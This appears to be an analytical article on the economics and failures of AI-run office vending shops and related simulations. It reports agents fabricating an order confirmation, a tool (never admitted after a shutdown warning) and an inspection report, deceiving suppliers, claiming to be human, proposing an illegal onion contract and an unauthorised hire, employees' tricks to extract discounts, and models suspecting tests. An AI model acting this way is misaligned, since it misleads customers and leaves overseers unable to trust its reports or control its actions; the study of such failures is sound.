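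Another employee suggested that Claudius rely on pre-orders for specialised items instead of responding to requests for what to stock, and Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service in the Slack channel. Pre-orders make sense for a small shop because it can wait until somebody wants an item before buying it. But special orders show what the keenest customers thought to ask for, while sales from a shelf show what people choose from the same limited range. One person's request for Chocomel, for example, doesn't show whether anyone else would buy a carton.

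### Did the fashion or the price cause the biggest loss?

The cost of the cube sale can be estimated from Anthropic's chart of the first shop's net worth. The chart covers 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. AI Weirdness' *When a chatbot runs your store* described the curve as a steady decline from $1,000, a slow recovery from $850 to $900, and then a sharp drop to $750. A fall from $900 to $750 is about 17%, which matches the one-day loss that Lewis-Kraus reported. TIME put the shop's value at the end of the experiment at just under $800.

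The famous loss was therefore only about $150. That averages a little less than $4 for each of the 40 cubes, although a few cubes sold at much larger losses could account for the whole amount.

An example helps separate the effect of customers' enthusiasm from the effect of Claudius's below-cost prices. Suppose each cube cost the shop $50. The table shows the shop's profit or loss if Claudius charged $46, which gives roughly the average loss above, or a more sensible $60.

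| Cubes sold | Price of $46 | Price of $60 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $4 loss | $10 profit |
| 40 | $160 loss | $400 profit |

In this example, the employees' enthusiasm makes the result 40 times larger, but the agent's price determines whether it is a profit or a loss. The pricing error would have cost the shop only about the price of a snack if there had been no fad, and correct prices would have made the fad the shop's biggest success that month.

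The two causes were probably connected. A cube is easier to buy as a joke when it is cheap, so the low price may have helped the fad spread, and discount codes made some cubes even cheaper. Some of the 40 cubes might not have sold at $60. The example's conclusion about blame still holds, because the shop would have done better selling fewer cubes at a profit than selling all of them at a loss.

The second phase supports this reading, because the shop could cater to the employees' odd taste without always losing money. Anthropic reported that the shop made a profit on some types of tungsten cube, though not all. Andon Labs had bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to sell cubes with logos profitably, and Claudius could now see what it had paid for its stock. An engraved cube isn't quite the same product as a plain one, so the comparison with the first phase is imperfect.

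### Company merchandise

By the second phase, the best seller was instead a custom product, a stress ball with Anthropic's name on it from Clothius, the merchandise agent. Anthropic published a chart of the 15 best-selling products across all its machines, with the profit margin on each. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* described the stress ball as first on the list, with a margin of more than 40%. Hats with the shop's name, "Vendings and Stuff", sold moderately well but at a loss of about 50%.

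A profit margin is normally the share of the selling price left after paying for the product. On that definition, a $10 stress ball with a 40% margin cost the shop $6, while a $10 hat with a margin of minus 50% cost it $15. Customers paid two-thirds of what the hats had cost the shop, and Anthropic was not entirely sure why they were so cheap. Moderate sales at that price don't show that anyone would have paid enough to cover the cost.

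Seymour Cash, the agents' chief executive, had ordered that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%. The hats sold at a margin far below that, and the stress ball probably fell short too, if its margin was in the forties. Many of Clothius's products still made a decent profit, so the agents could price well without following the order.

The stress ball came first in a chart that ranked individual products. Such a ranking favours a single popular design over drinks and snacks that come in many varieties. If employees bought 60 stress balls and 20 cans of each of ten drinks, for example, the stress ball would top the list even though the shop had sold 200 drinks.

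Anthropic's employees also had an unusual reason to want branded goods from the shop, which was that they could hardly get them anywhere else. Employees of technology companies usually expect free T-shirts and similar items, but Lewis-Kraus found that Anthropic banned nearly all branded merchandise for security reasons. A notice at the office exit reminded people to hide their badges when they left. A stress ball may have been especially suitable because it can stay on a desk.

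The scarcity of company-branded goods probably helped the margins as well. Customers can compare the price of a $3 soft drink with a supermarket's, but they have no reference price for a stress ball made for one company. If an office gave away branded goods, demand for them in its shop might be much lower, even if the customers were as wealthy and as fond of jokes.

The merchandise seems to have sold well as the shop's finances improved. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chart of weekly profits showed heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. The timing fits the idea that merchandise helped, but the shop had also gained better models, tools and pricing procedures. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from merchandise such as stress balls without knowing each product's profit in dollars.

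### Free drinks and a $100 offer

The free food and drink in Anthropic's office reduced demand for ordinary products such as the $3.00 Coke Zero. An employee might still buy a can by mistake, or when the free ones had run out.

The $100 offer for a six-pack of Irn-Bru shows the opposite distortion. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. Accepting the offer would have earned the shop $85 before delivery and other costs, more than half of what it lost on its worst day.

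Either drink would satisfy someone who was only thirsty, so thirst can't explain the difference between $3 and more than $16 a can. The person who offered $100 for a six-pack wanted something that the free refrigerator didn't contain, or wanted to see what the agent would do. In either case, a single offer is poor evidence of a market. If Claudius had bought 20 six-packs to sell at $100 each, it might have sold only one, because other employees were happy with the free Coke.

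Free drinks therefore affected the mix of sales as well as the total. They replaced many of the routine purchases that an ordinary vending machine depends on, which left the shop to sell what the company did not provide. The apparent taste for strange products among AI company employees may be partly due to their already getting ordinary food and drinks for free.

Demand for one product seems to have been more ordinary. Claudius raised the price of Sumo Citrus, a large, easy-to-peel mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95 because demand was high. It was the only price Claudius raised for that reason in the first phase. Anthropic did not publish sales from before and after the 18% increase, so we can't tell how much employees cared about the price. The episode does show that some employees would pay for fruit that was neither a joke nor a special order.

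### About $28 a head

Despite the stranger purchases, users of Andon Labs' seven machines spent an average of only about $28 each. The machines had opened at different times over roughly half a year. If the average user had access to one for three months, they spent about $9 a month, the price of three cans of Coke Zero.

Spending may have varied widely around the average. If 50 of the 500 users had each spent $150 on special orders, they would account for $7,500 of the $14,000 in sales, and the other 450 would have spent about $14 each. Andon Labs did not publish how spending was distributed, so the sales could have come mostly from a few enthusiasts or from many people buying an occasional snack. The average also covers only users, and it would be lower if it included employees who never bought or wrote anything.

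Seymour Cash's revenue target for the third quarter of 2025 was $15,000, more than the seven machines' recorded total up to late August. When it messaged Claudius about the target, sales for the quarter stood at $2,649.20. It misstated the remaining gap by about $64, which is a reason to be careful with figures that come only from the agents.

A proper comparison would need figures for spending per person at ordinary office machines, preferably in companies that also provide free food. Published rankings of popular vending products don't include those figures, but they show how different the usual mix is. VendingMarketWatch's *PicoCooler Vision 2025*, a trade article about one brand of unattended cooler, described a best-seller list dominated by health-conscious products that also included chocolate chip cookies and king-sized Twix bars. The article promotes the cooler, but its list is what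 one would expect from people buying lunch. Customers also can't place special orders with a cooler, which explains some of the difference.

### Did people pay for what they took?

Sales figures record only the goods that people paid for, and both the refrigerator and its checkout relied on trust. The best evidence about how office workers behave under such a system comes from one bagel seller's business. The magazine article *What the Bagel Man Saw* (Dubner and Levitt, 2004) reported the seller's payment figures, and the academic article *White-Collar Crime Writ Small* (Levitt, 2006) later analysed the business.

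The seller, identified as Paul F., left bagels and a cash box in the snack rooms of companies around Washington each morning and collected the money before lunch. He eventually supplied 140 companies. He could calculate how much people had failed to pay by comparing the money with the number of bagels taken. The payment rate was about 87% in the summer of 2001 and rose to about 89% after the 11 September attacks.

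Unpaid goods can cut a small shop's profit by a larger percentage than these rates. A shop that buys a drink for $1.80 and sells it for $3 has a 40% margin and makes $1.20 per drink if everyone pays. If customers pay for only 87% of the drinks, the shop receives an average of $2.61 and makes $0.81 per drink, so a 13% loss of revenue cuts profit by about a third.

The employee's report that several people had taken things from Claudius's refrigerator without paying is unsurprising, since a bagel seller would expect the same in an office with hundreds of employees. It is weak evidence that AI company employees are unusually dishonest, or that they were stealing to test the agent. A staffed checkout would have prevented most of the theft, whoever the customers were.

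Some of Dubner and Levitt's findings suggest that Anthropic's employees might have paid more reliably than average. In the office where Paul F. worked before starting his business, people knew him and paid about 95% of the time. Many Anthropic employees were fond of Claudius and knew the people running the project, which could have had a similar effect. Offices with a few dozen employees also paid 3% to 5% more than those with a few hundred, probably because people in a small office are easier to recognise and more easily ashamed.

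There are also reasons to expect more cheating at Anthropic. Its employees were used to taking drinks for free, and some may have found it easier to cheat software than to cheat Paul F., who delivered his bagels himself before dawn. Their high pay offers little reassurance, because Paul F. believed that senior employees cheated more than junior ones. This was only his impression, based partly on one company where the executives had their own floor.

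Honesty about small purchases may also change over time. *Bagels at work* describes companies that removed the cashiers from their staff restaurants. Payment at first stayed the same or even improved, but it later got worse, and some of the companies changed their minds. Measuring payment only in a shop's first month could therefore overstate how honest its customers are.

Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs published a payment rate for its machines. Calculating one would mean comparing the stock that disappeared with the payments that arrived, and missing money would not always mean theft. For a time, Claudius told customers to send Venmo payments to an account it had made up, so an employee who followed those instructions would have looked the same in the shop's accounts as one who stole.

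## Which failures had other causes, and which did employees prevent?

Some of the best-known failures in the office shops began without a customer tricking the agent. Similar failures occurred in simulated shops, where no customer could talk to the agent. Employees therefore deserve less blame for some failures than the stories suggest. They also stopped some mistakes from going ahead, including a contract that US law forbids.

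### Two tests of cause

Two questions help separate the customers' part in a failure from other causes. The first is whether a customer's message triggered the failure. The second is whether the same kind of failure also occurs in simulated shops whose buyers do not scheme.

A message that triggers a failure is evidence against the employees only if ordinary customers would be unlikely to send it. Asking where an order is doesn't count, because customers of any shop ask that. If a failure also appears in a simulation, scheming customers were not necessary for it. Its absence from a simulation is weaker evidence, because the simulation may have given the agent no chance to make that mistake.

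### How do simulated shops fail?

Vending-Bench is the natural comparison, because Andon Labs reused most of its code for the Anthropic shop. In their February 2025 paper, Backlund and Petersson gave each agent $500, charged it $2 a day for the machine's location, and let it find suppliers, order stock by email and set prices. A formula simulates the buyers. For each product, a language model makes up a reference price, the normal daily sales, and the price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price changes). If a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2, and each 1% increase in price cuts sales by 1.5%, the shop would sell about 8.5 cans a day at $2.20. The program then adjusts this figure for the season, the day of the week, the weather and the range of products, and adds random variation.

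The simulated buyers cannot beg for a discount or invent an earlier promise. The simulated suppliers were language models that answered emails, and Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that their instructions did not make them adversarial. He thought the simulation was a better guide than a trial in an AI lab's office to how people would treat a machine if nobody told them a language model ran it. Backlund expected people to mess with any agent they could chat to.

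Many runs collapsed even though nobody was trying to cheat the agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average in the 2025 paper, about $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in at least one of its five runs. Collapses usually began with a small misunderstanding about deliveries. A supplier's email gave an expected arrival date, and on the morning of that day the agent assumed the goods had already arrived. When it couldn't put them in the machine, it treated the problem as a crisis instead of waiting a few hours.

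In one such run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, mistook the continuing $2 fee for theft and wrote to the FBI. The simulation gave agents no way to close the business and keep their money, which contributed to the escalation. A full memory does not seem to explain the collapses. Across nine models, Petersson and Backlund found almost no correlation (0.17) between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped.

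Those results are out of date, because by the summer of 2025 Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 had made a profit in all five of their runs. The current version of the test is harder. It lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the table in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of about $15,515. That is roughly a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong strategy could earn. But the model's results varied so little that no run could have ended near zero, so sudden collapse no longer seems to be the main weakness of the best models.

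Newer models pose a different problem for the simulation test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. It reportedly recognised the test, recalled details from the original paper, and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. An agent that doubts whether its customers are real may treat them differently from how it would treat people in an office.

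*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner comparison for current models because the buyers in its simulation never write to the agent and the suppliers don't cheat. The simulation is built from the sales records of 99 real vending machines, and one agent runs 20 machines for 180 days. In October 2026, four of the five models tested, all but GPT-6.1 Sol, finished with less than a simple rule-based program did.

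All 15 runs in AutoVend made a profit, so none failed as completely as the worst runs of 2025. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 ended with about half as much money as the rule-based program, and its machines were empty about a quarter of the time, often while the warehouse held suitable products. Customers did not cause this failure. AutoVend is better evidence about stocking than about pricing, because Shi and colleagues had to assume how strongly buyers would react to prices.

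AI agents running real businesses have also lost money without customers talking them into giving away goods. In a test that Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026, three models each started five online businesses and ran them without human help. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), though that is too short a time to judge a new business. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, including $65 spent on advertising, but it sold nothing. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists another business with two sales and a loss of $503.

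### An invented bank account and an invented meeting

The made-up Venmo account is probably the clearest failure that wasn't the employees' fault. Customers may have triggered it by asking how to pay, but that is a normal question, and Anthropic did not report that anyone had suggested a false account. This mistake could not occur in Vending-Bench, where buyers pay automatically, but simulated agents got other facts about money wrong. One running on Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting balance.

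The identity episode of 31 March to 1 April 2025 began in an exchange with Andon Labs. Anthropic reported that on the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, though nobody by that name worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

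Petersson explained on The Cognitive Revolution how the problem reached the customers. Claudius had been arguing with Backlund, whose short messages it considered unprofessional, and had started to write as if it were human. It was also talking to Anthropic's employees at the time, and it began writing as if it were human to them too, including some who were only asking about their orders.

Employees may even have helped end the episode. When they pointed out that this was impossible, Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Petersson recalled that it also insisted it was a real person, until someone asked whether this was an April Fool's joke. Claudius then wrote notes about a meeting with the security team that never took place. According to the notes, it had learned there that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. It gave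 employees this explanation and went back to normal.

Anthropic said it did not understand exactly what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered. It also noted that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, since Claudius was using Slack while its instructions described email. The episode resembles the simulated run that ended with a letter to the FBI. In both cases, the agent started from a false belief about restocking and made further false claims to defend it. Neither failure required a customer who wanted to trick the agent.

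### What did the agents write to each other at night?

No customer took part in the overnight conversations between Claudius and Seymour Cash. Anthropic reported that its team sometimes woke to find that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, they celebrated revenue supposedly rising from nothing to $527 in 12 hours and 47 minutes, with an "infinite pipeline" to follow.

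Andon Labs found that exaggerated language was often strongest between agents and seemed to grow as models responded to their own and each other's messages. The founders' instructions may have contributed. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that in one set-up they had prompted a chief executive agent to build a vending empire, and "empire" was one of the words Andon Labs later found worrying.

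The simulation test gives a similar result. A Vending-Bench agent running on Claude 3.5 Haiku believed a supplier had taken its money without sending the goods, because it had checked its stock only once, before they arrived. It threatened the supplier with legal action, at first giving 30 days' notice and eventually giving one second to pay $30,926.50. No second agent encouraged it, although the program sent an automatic reminder to continue whenever the agent failed to use a tool. Petersson thought these repeated reminders might have contributed to the collapses.

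Customers had a small part in one of these episodes. When several asked for refunds and Andon Labs was slow to respond, the chief executive agent began writing about a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many useless notes and tasks. Refund requests are normal, so a shop with ordinary customers and slow support could have the same problem. Anthropic eventually stopped Seymour Cash's all-night rambling with firmer instructions.

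### When the founders asked the questions

The fabricated order confirmation probably began with an ordinary customer's question, but the agent forged it in response to a challenge from the people running the experiment. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that when customers asked about an order, the agent would say it was on its way before contacting the supplier. When Andon Labs once challenged the agent about this and asked for the order confirmation, it wrote an email that looked like one, sent it to itself, and forwarded it to Andon Labs as proof.

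The same is true of the main published evidence of deception. Andon Labs gave three detailed examples in August 2025, and in all three one of its founders asked the questions. In one, Petersson's question about fair prices led the agent to invent a pricing department. In another, Backlund asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. The agent falsely said it had a program that filled a shopping cart and then waited for a human to confirm the purchase.

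Backlund said he didn't believe the tool existed and asked for its name and required inputs, which the agent supplied. When he warned that Andon Labs might replace the model or shut the system down, the agent agreed to stop using the tool but never admitted to inventing it. An ordinary customer would rarely question a shopkeeper this way and couldn't threaten to shut it down.

In the third example, Petersson asked for the machine's latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist, and invited the agent to paste it into the chat. The agent, running on gpt-oss-20b, wrote in its reasoning that it did not have the report, but then invented an inspection date, a list of findings and a link. It also claimed to have emailed him a copy. His request assumed that the report existed, which made an invented answer more likely, but the agent could have told him it had no report to send.

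The examples are good evidence that the agents would invent things to satisfy someone. But because the founders' questions prompted them, they don't show how often a customer would receive a forged document. False information about late orders is a better guide to what ordinary customers would experience, because people ask about late orders anyway. Andon Labs said its agents gave false information "from time to time" and that most of it was unintentional.

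Claudius made some things up without being asked a leading question. Backlund recalled that Claudius once mentioned a friend it had met at an international snack conference. When people asked it to invite this friend to speak at the office, Claudius replied that they had only chatted briefly and it wouldn't feel comfortable asking. The employees' playful request prompted the excuse, but Claudius had already invented the friend.

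Simulated agents also make things up. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers, and that Claude Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories for its negotiations. These agents lied to save money, while the office agents mostly lied to please people, but neither kind of lie required scheming customers.

### Mistakes that employees stopped

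The employees also made the agents look more competent by stepping in. One case began when a product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically, proposing 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions directly and settle any difference from the agreed price with the shop. If onions had cost $1 a pound in January, the shop would have owed the engineer $140.

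Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts, so Seymour Cash cancelled the plan before it became an illegal deal. Anthropic did not say whether the engineer knew about the law. Under the trigger test, a customer caused this failure.

In a simulation, no colleague is there to object. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that the model recognised that price-fixing could break US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. This suggests that the onion contract might have been a risk even if the agents had known the law, although the two cases involved different models and different incentives.

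Employees also stopped Claudius from hiring a security guard. After one of them reported the thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius proposed messaging the unknown thieves to demand payment. It then offered that employee $10 an hour to guard the shop. A colleague replied that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum. Claudius backed down, adding that the job would have needed approval from the chief executive, Seymour Cash, anyway. That approval would have been a weak safeguard because Cash was so lenient.

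### Which corrections lasted?

Employees' objections were more effective at stopping individual deals than at changing the agent's general behavior. The table compares six objections and lists who would probably have been harmed if no one had objected.

| What employees questioned | Result | Who would have suffered? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling Coke Zero beside free cans | The agent changed nothing | The shop |
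| The 25% staff discount | Discount codes returned within days | The shop |
| The $1 Happy Hour | The agent cancelled orders | The shop |
| The onion contract | Seymour Cash cancelled it; Anthropic reported no repeat | The shop and perhaps the engineer |
| The $10 security job | Claudius backed down; Anthropic reported no repeat | The guard and the shop |
| The promise to deliver in person | Claudius returned to normal after the April Fool's explanation | Customers waiting for goods |

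The onion contract had to be stopped only once, but ending the staff discount required Claudius to apply a new policy to every later sale, which it failed to do. New requests from other employees may have led it to abandon the policy, but an agent can also repeat a mistake it has corrected when there are no customers. In AutoVend, an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash tried to put more items into its machines than the warehouse held. It corrected the mistake, then tried the same impossible plan five days later.

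Poor use of notes may be part of the reason. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that agents in Vending-Bench kept adding to their notes but never really went back to them. If Claudius did the same, it could have written down the new discount policy and then not checked it before the next sale.

Corrections lasted only when the developers built them into the scaffold. Anthropic said that the required checks on prices and delivery times were among its most effective changes, and that better prompts had helped with unwise discounts. It compared such procedures to institutional memory. The agent's instructions are present for every decision and don't get lost among old messages, as a colleague's good advice in Slack soon does.

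### Would ordinary customers have objected?

Ordinary customers would probably report mistakes that cost them money. Someone who paid into the invented Venmo account would complain when the shop asked for payment again, and someone waiting for an order would ask where it was. Customers would have much less reason to question a discount or a $1 price. The employee who objected to the 25% discount was arguing against a benefit for Anthropic's own staff, which is unusual for a customer.

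The shared channel also made corrections more likely. One employee asked for the contract, and another who knew about the onion law could step in because colleagues could see the conversation. A shared channel might therefore lead to more warnings whether a shop's customers are a lab's employees or members of the public.

Employees' warnings could affect a shop's finances as much as their tricks. A 25% discount on goods listed at $2,000, roughly what an average machine had sold by August 2025, costs $500, or two and a half times what Claudius lost to the invented promise. The objection to the staff discount spared Anthropic's shop the cost of that discount for only a few days. Neither company counted the mistakes that employees prevented, so nobody knows whether the agents would have done better or worse financially with customers who neither tricked nor warned them.

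## Did being studied, or growing bored, change how employees behaved?

Anthropic's employees knew that researchers were studying the shop, which may have encouraged mischief. The shop stayed in their office for months, and boredom may later have reduced the mischief. Boredom also makes the shop's finances harder to interpret, because employees lost interest in discounts while Anthropic was improving the agent.

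### How much does being studied change people?

The best-known example of reactivity comes from the Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers changed the lighting in rooms where women assembled relays and wound coils to test whether better light raised output. In the usual telling, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the workers responded to the attention. Social scientists call this the Hawthorne effect.

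For decades nobody properly analysed the Hawthorne lighting data, and most researchers thought they no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Output jumped just as much on Mondays when the engineers left the lights alone as on Mondays when they changed them. It was 3% to 4% higher during the experiments than before they began, but this difference disappeared with stricter controls for the room, month and year. In the journal version, Levitt and List (2011) called the famous descriptions of the data "entirely fictional", though they saw hints of a subtler effect.

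People may also guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly, which economists call experimenter demand. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) measured this effect in online experiments with about 19,000 participants. The researchers told some participants that they expected them to work, invest or give more than normal, and told others that they expected less. The two groups' behaviour differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people normally differ from one another). When the researchers said that doing more, or less, would be a favour to them, the difference grew to 0.6 standard deviations.

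In a task where people could share money with a stranger, those given a hint to give less gave 17% less than those given a hint to give more. When people were asked to give less or more as a favour, the gap was 42%. De Quidt and colleagues had the same people do a task before and after such a request. About 65% changed their behaviour as asked, 30% did not change and 5% did the opposite.

Even a modest rise in employees' average playfulness could greatly increase the number who try to trick an office shop's agent. Suppose playfulness follows a bell curve, and only people at least two standard deviations above the average try to trick the agent. Among Andon Labs' 500 users, that would be about 11 people. If the study made everyone more playful by 0.13 standard deviations, the number would rise to about 15, and a shift of 0.6 would raise it to about 40. Nobody has measured how far a study shifts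 people's taste for pranks, so these figures are only illustrative.

### Why an invitation to test may encourage mischief

Experimenter demand usually makes people behave better, because most researchers seem to want good behaviour. A factory worker might assume that the engineers hope for higher output, and someone sharing money in front of a researcher might want to look generous. In the office shops, the agent's failures were useful to the researchers, so an employee who wanted to please them could do so by cheating the agent.

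The thought of the owner, who would lose money and might recognise them, probably stops most people from cheating a small shop. Here the shopkeeper was software, and the people running the experiment were glad to hear about its mistakes.

But an employee could also reasonably have concluded the opposite, that the researchers wanted the agent to succeed, because it had instructions to make a profit. That could explain some of the warnings about bad deals. The same wish to help the researchers could lead one person to ask for $50,000 of credit and another to tell the agent to cancel the order.

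This explanation of the employees' motives is an inference. Employees knew about the experiment, many of them tried to trick the agent, and the organisers welcomed it, but the trials don't show that employees did it because it was welcome. Some may have talked Claudius into giving them items, such as a bag of chips, just because they wanted them.

### How one trick led to another

The evidence for spillover between customers, where one customer builds on an offer the agent made to another, is better because some of it is visible in the messages. Ben asked for 1,000 credits directly after the agent had offered one to Mark. When the agent added a $1 Cybertruck to an order, the order already contained "Lisa's premium bundle", which seems to have started as another customer's deal.

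Some tricks were also visible to colleagues, which gave them encouragement that a discount obtained in a private conversation would not have. After an employee convinced Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji, everyone who wrote to the agent could see that somebody had succeeded. The trust scores that one customer requested also appeared in the agent's replies to other people.

It is harder to show that people copied a trick because it had become a joke. The vote on the chief executive's name ran to hundreds of messages, and Petersson told Latent Space that it was among the ten funniest things to happen in the project. He said the false claim about Apple's employees came early in the vote. The similar claim about votes for "Big Dawg" may have been copied from it, but inventing votes is an obvious way to cheat, so someone may have thought of it independently.

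Copying makes losses very sensitive to how interested employees are. Suppose each successful trick leads to an average of 0.8 more. One original trick leads to 0.8 copies, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of five successful tricks. If colleagues become less interested and each trick leads to only 0.5 more, the total is two. The number of successful tricks would fall by 60%, even with employees coming up with just as many new ideas and the agent being no harder to fool.

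In the first version of the shop, customers could also affect one another through the agent, because a single agent switched between all the conversations and what it had agreed with one person could influence its reply to the next. Backlund told Latent Space that the second version had several branches of the agent, each concentrating on its own conversation and sharing only some memory. The aim was to answer customers better when ten wrote at once. The change probably also made a concession in one conversation less likely to affect another, although employees could still read each other's messages.

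### Did employees get bored, or did the tricks stop working?

According to Anthropic, employees first began to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Later, their attempts to find flaws generally slowed. They had been testing the agent for many months, and an AI-run shop in the office had come to seem normal. Anthropic brought in journalists because it thought the novelty might be wearing off.

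In Anthropic's account, the employees' boredom helped the shop succeed, but Petersson told Lichtenberg that the shop had become a bit boring after six months because it was doing so well. Both could be true. An agent that gives away fewer things is less fun to bother, and when fewer people bother it, it has fewer chances to make a mistake.

Monthly counts of attempted tricks could show which change came first, but neither company published them. In August 2025, Andon Labs still reported several attempts on most days at every machine, and by December Anthropic was describing a slowdown. These reports are consistent with a decline during the autumn, but Andon Labs was also describing machines at other companies, where employees may have been at a different stage.

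Because employees moved on to other tricks, the change in their behavior is harder to follow in the shop's accounts. The discount count would no longer include someone who gave up on discount codes and tried to buy gold below its market price. The number of discounts could therefore have fallen even if customers behaved no better.

Employees in New York and London got their own shops only in the second phase, so the idea was presumably fresher for them than for their colleagues in San Francisco. If they went through the same stages as those colleagues, figures that combine the offices would mix bored customers with curious ones.

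### What did the chief executive change?

Andon Labs firmly instructed Seymour Cash to put profit first, but Cash soon gave in when Claudius pleaded on a customer's behalf. Petersson told Latent Space he suspected that both agents were still helpful assistants underneath, and that their training showed more as their own messages filled the context window.

Whether the shop gave away less after Cash arrived depends on how much each kind of concession had cost before. The table applies Anthropic's reported changes to two invented shops that differ only in how much they had paid in refunds. It assumes that the average value of each kind of concession stayed the same.

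| Concession | Reported change | Shop with few refunds | Shop with many refunds |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Discounts | Down about 80% | $100 → $20 | $100 → $20 |
| Free items | Down by half | $40 → $20 | $40 → $20 |
| Refunds | Tripled | $20 → $60 | $50 → $150 |
| Store credits | Doubled | $20 → $40 | $20 → $40 |
| Total | Not published | $180 → $140 | $210 → $230 |

The first shop saves $40 and the second loses another $20. The reported changes are also in total concessions, not concessions per sale. If sales had doubled in the meantime, a tripling of refunds would mean only 50% more refunds per sale, and discounts per sale would have fallen by a larger percentage than total discounts did.

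If Cash treated all kinds of request alike, its refusals can't explain most of that fall, because it turned down only about one in nine of Claudius's requests for leniency. Claudius may have become stricter before it asked Cash, customers may have asked for less, or refunds and credits may have replaced discounts. Cash may also have refused discounts more often than refunds, but Anthropic did not break down its decisions by type.

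Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. Clothius, the merchandise agent, was more useful, partly because it had a separate job, according to Anthropic. Backlund said that by spring 2026 Cash was running new projects such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled everyday requests.

### Why the profit isn't all the agent's doing

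The shop's profits improved in the second phase, but the agent's scaffold, its model and its customers all changed during the same months. The effect of the customers is easy to underestimate, because a shop with bored customers can have the same accounts as a shop with a stricter agent. Suppose 100 people each buy an item that costs the shop $8, paying $5 if they get a discount and $10 if they don't. Each discount turns a $2 profit into a $3 loss, so the shop is $5 better off whether a bored customer doesn't ask for a discount or a stricter agent refuses one.

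| Situation | Customers who ask | Share the agent grants | Discounts | Profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At first | 50 | 100% | 50 | −$50 |
| Bored customers, same agent | 10 | 100% | 10 | $150 |
| Same customers, stricter agent | 50 | 20% | 10 | $150 |

In both of the later situations, discounts fall by 80%, as they did at Anthropic, and the shop goes from a loss to a profit. But the agent in the second row has learned nothing, so if new customers arrived and half of them asked for discounts, the shop would lose money again. Anthropic's published figures don't show which situation occurred, and it was probably a mixture of both.

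Some of the improvement almost certainly came from better tools and procedures. Requiring customers to use a payment link before the shop ordered anything would protect it however hard they tried to cheat. Seeing what each item had cost would help the agent avoid losses on sales to honest customers. Anthropic also reported that Claudius had become much better at serving customers who acted in good faith, which employees' boredom can't explain.

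It is much harder to say how much each change contributed. Anthropic noted that it kept adjusting the system throughout, so there was no clean break between the two phases. Even a clear date for each change would not be enough to isolate its effect if employees were losing interest in the same weeks.

The Hawthorne data could mislead in a similar way. In the second round of lighting experiments, the engineers changed the lights in only one of the three rooms, and output there peaked about 20% above its original level. Levitt and List found that output had also risen substantially in the other rooms, especially one of them, although the experiments there had stopped. Without those rooms for comparison, the rise in the first might have been credited to the experiment. Anthropic had no comparison shop where the agent stayed the same while the customers grew bored.

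### Can strange customers make an agent suspect a test?

Employees' behaviour may also affect what the agent believes about its situation. A request for a $1 Cybertruck, for example, is a clue that the agent is being tested, because testers make such requests far more often than shoppers do. Andon Labs had this effect in mind when it considered moving to less hostile settings.

A few clues like this can be enough to convince an agent that it is being tested. Suppose an agent initially puts the chance of being in a test at 10%, and a certain kind of strange request is 20 times as common in tests as in ordinary shops. After one such request, the agent should put the chance at about 69%. After a second, unrelated one, it should put it at about 98%. In an office where people try several tricks a day, a model that reasoned this way would become suspicious within a day.

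The agents of 2025 showed little sign of such suspicion. One accepted the Cybertruck order with enthusiasm, and Claudius believed that 164,000 votes had come from Apple. Newer models are often warier. Claude Fable 5.2 was reportedly suspicious of complaining customers in Vending-Bench, which is not unusual. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) notes that models often write that they are being tested, guess what the test is for and occasionally change their behaviour as a result. Developers can look for such suspicion in the reasoning that a model writes as it plans, but this may be getting harder. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening.

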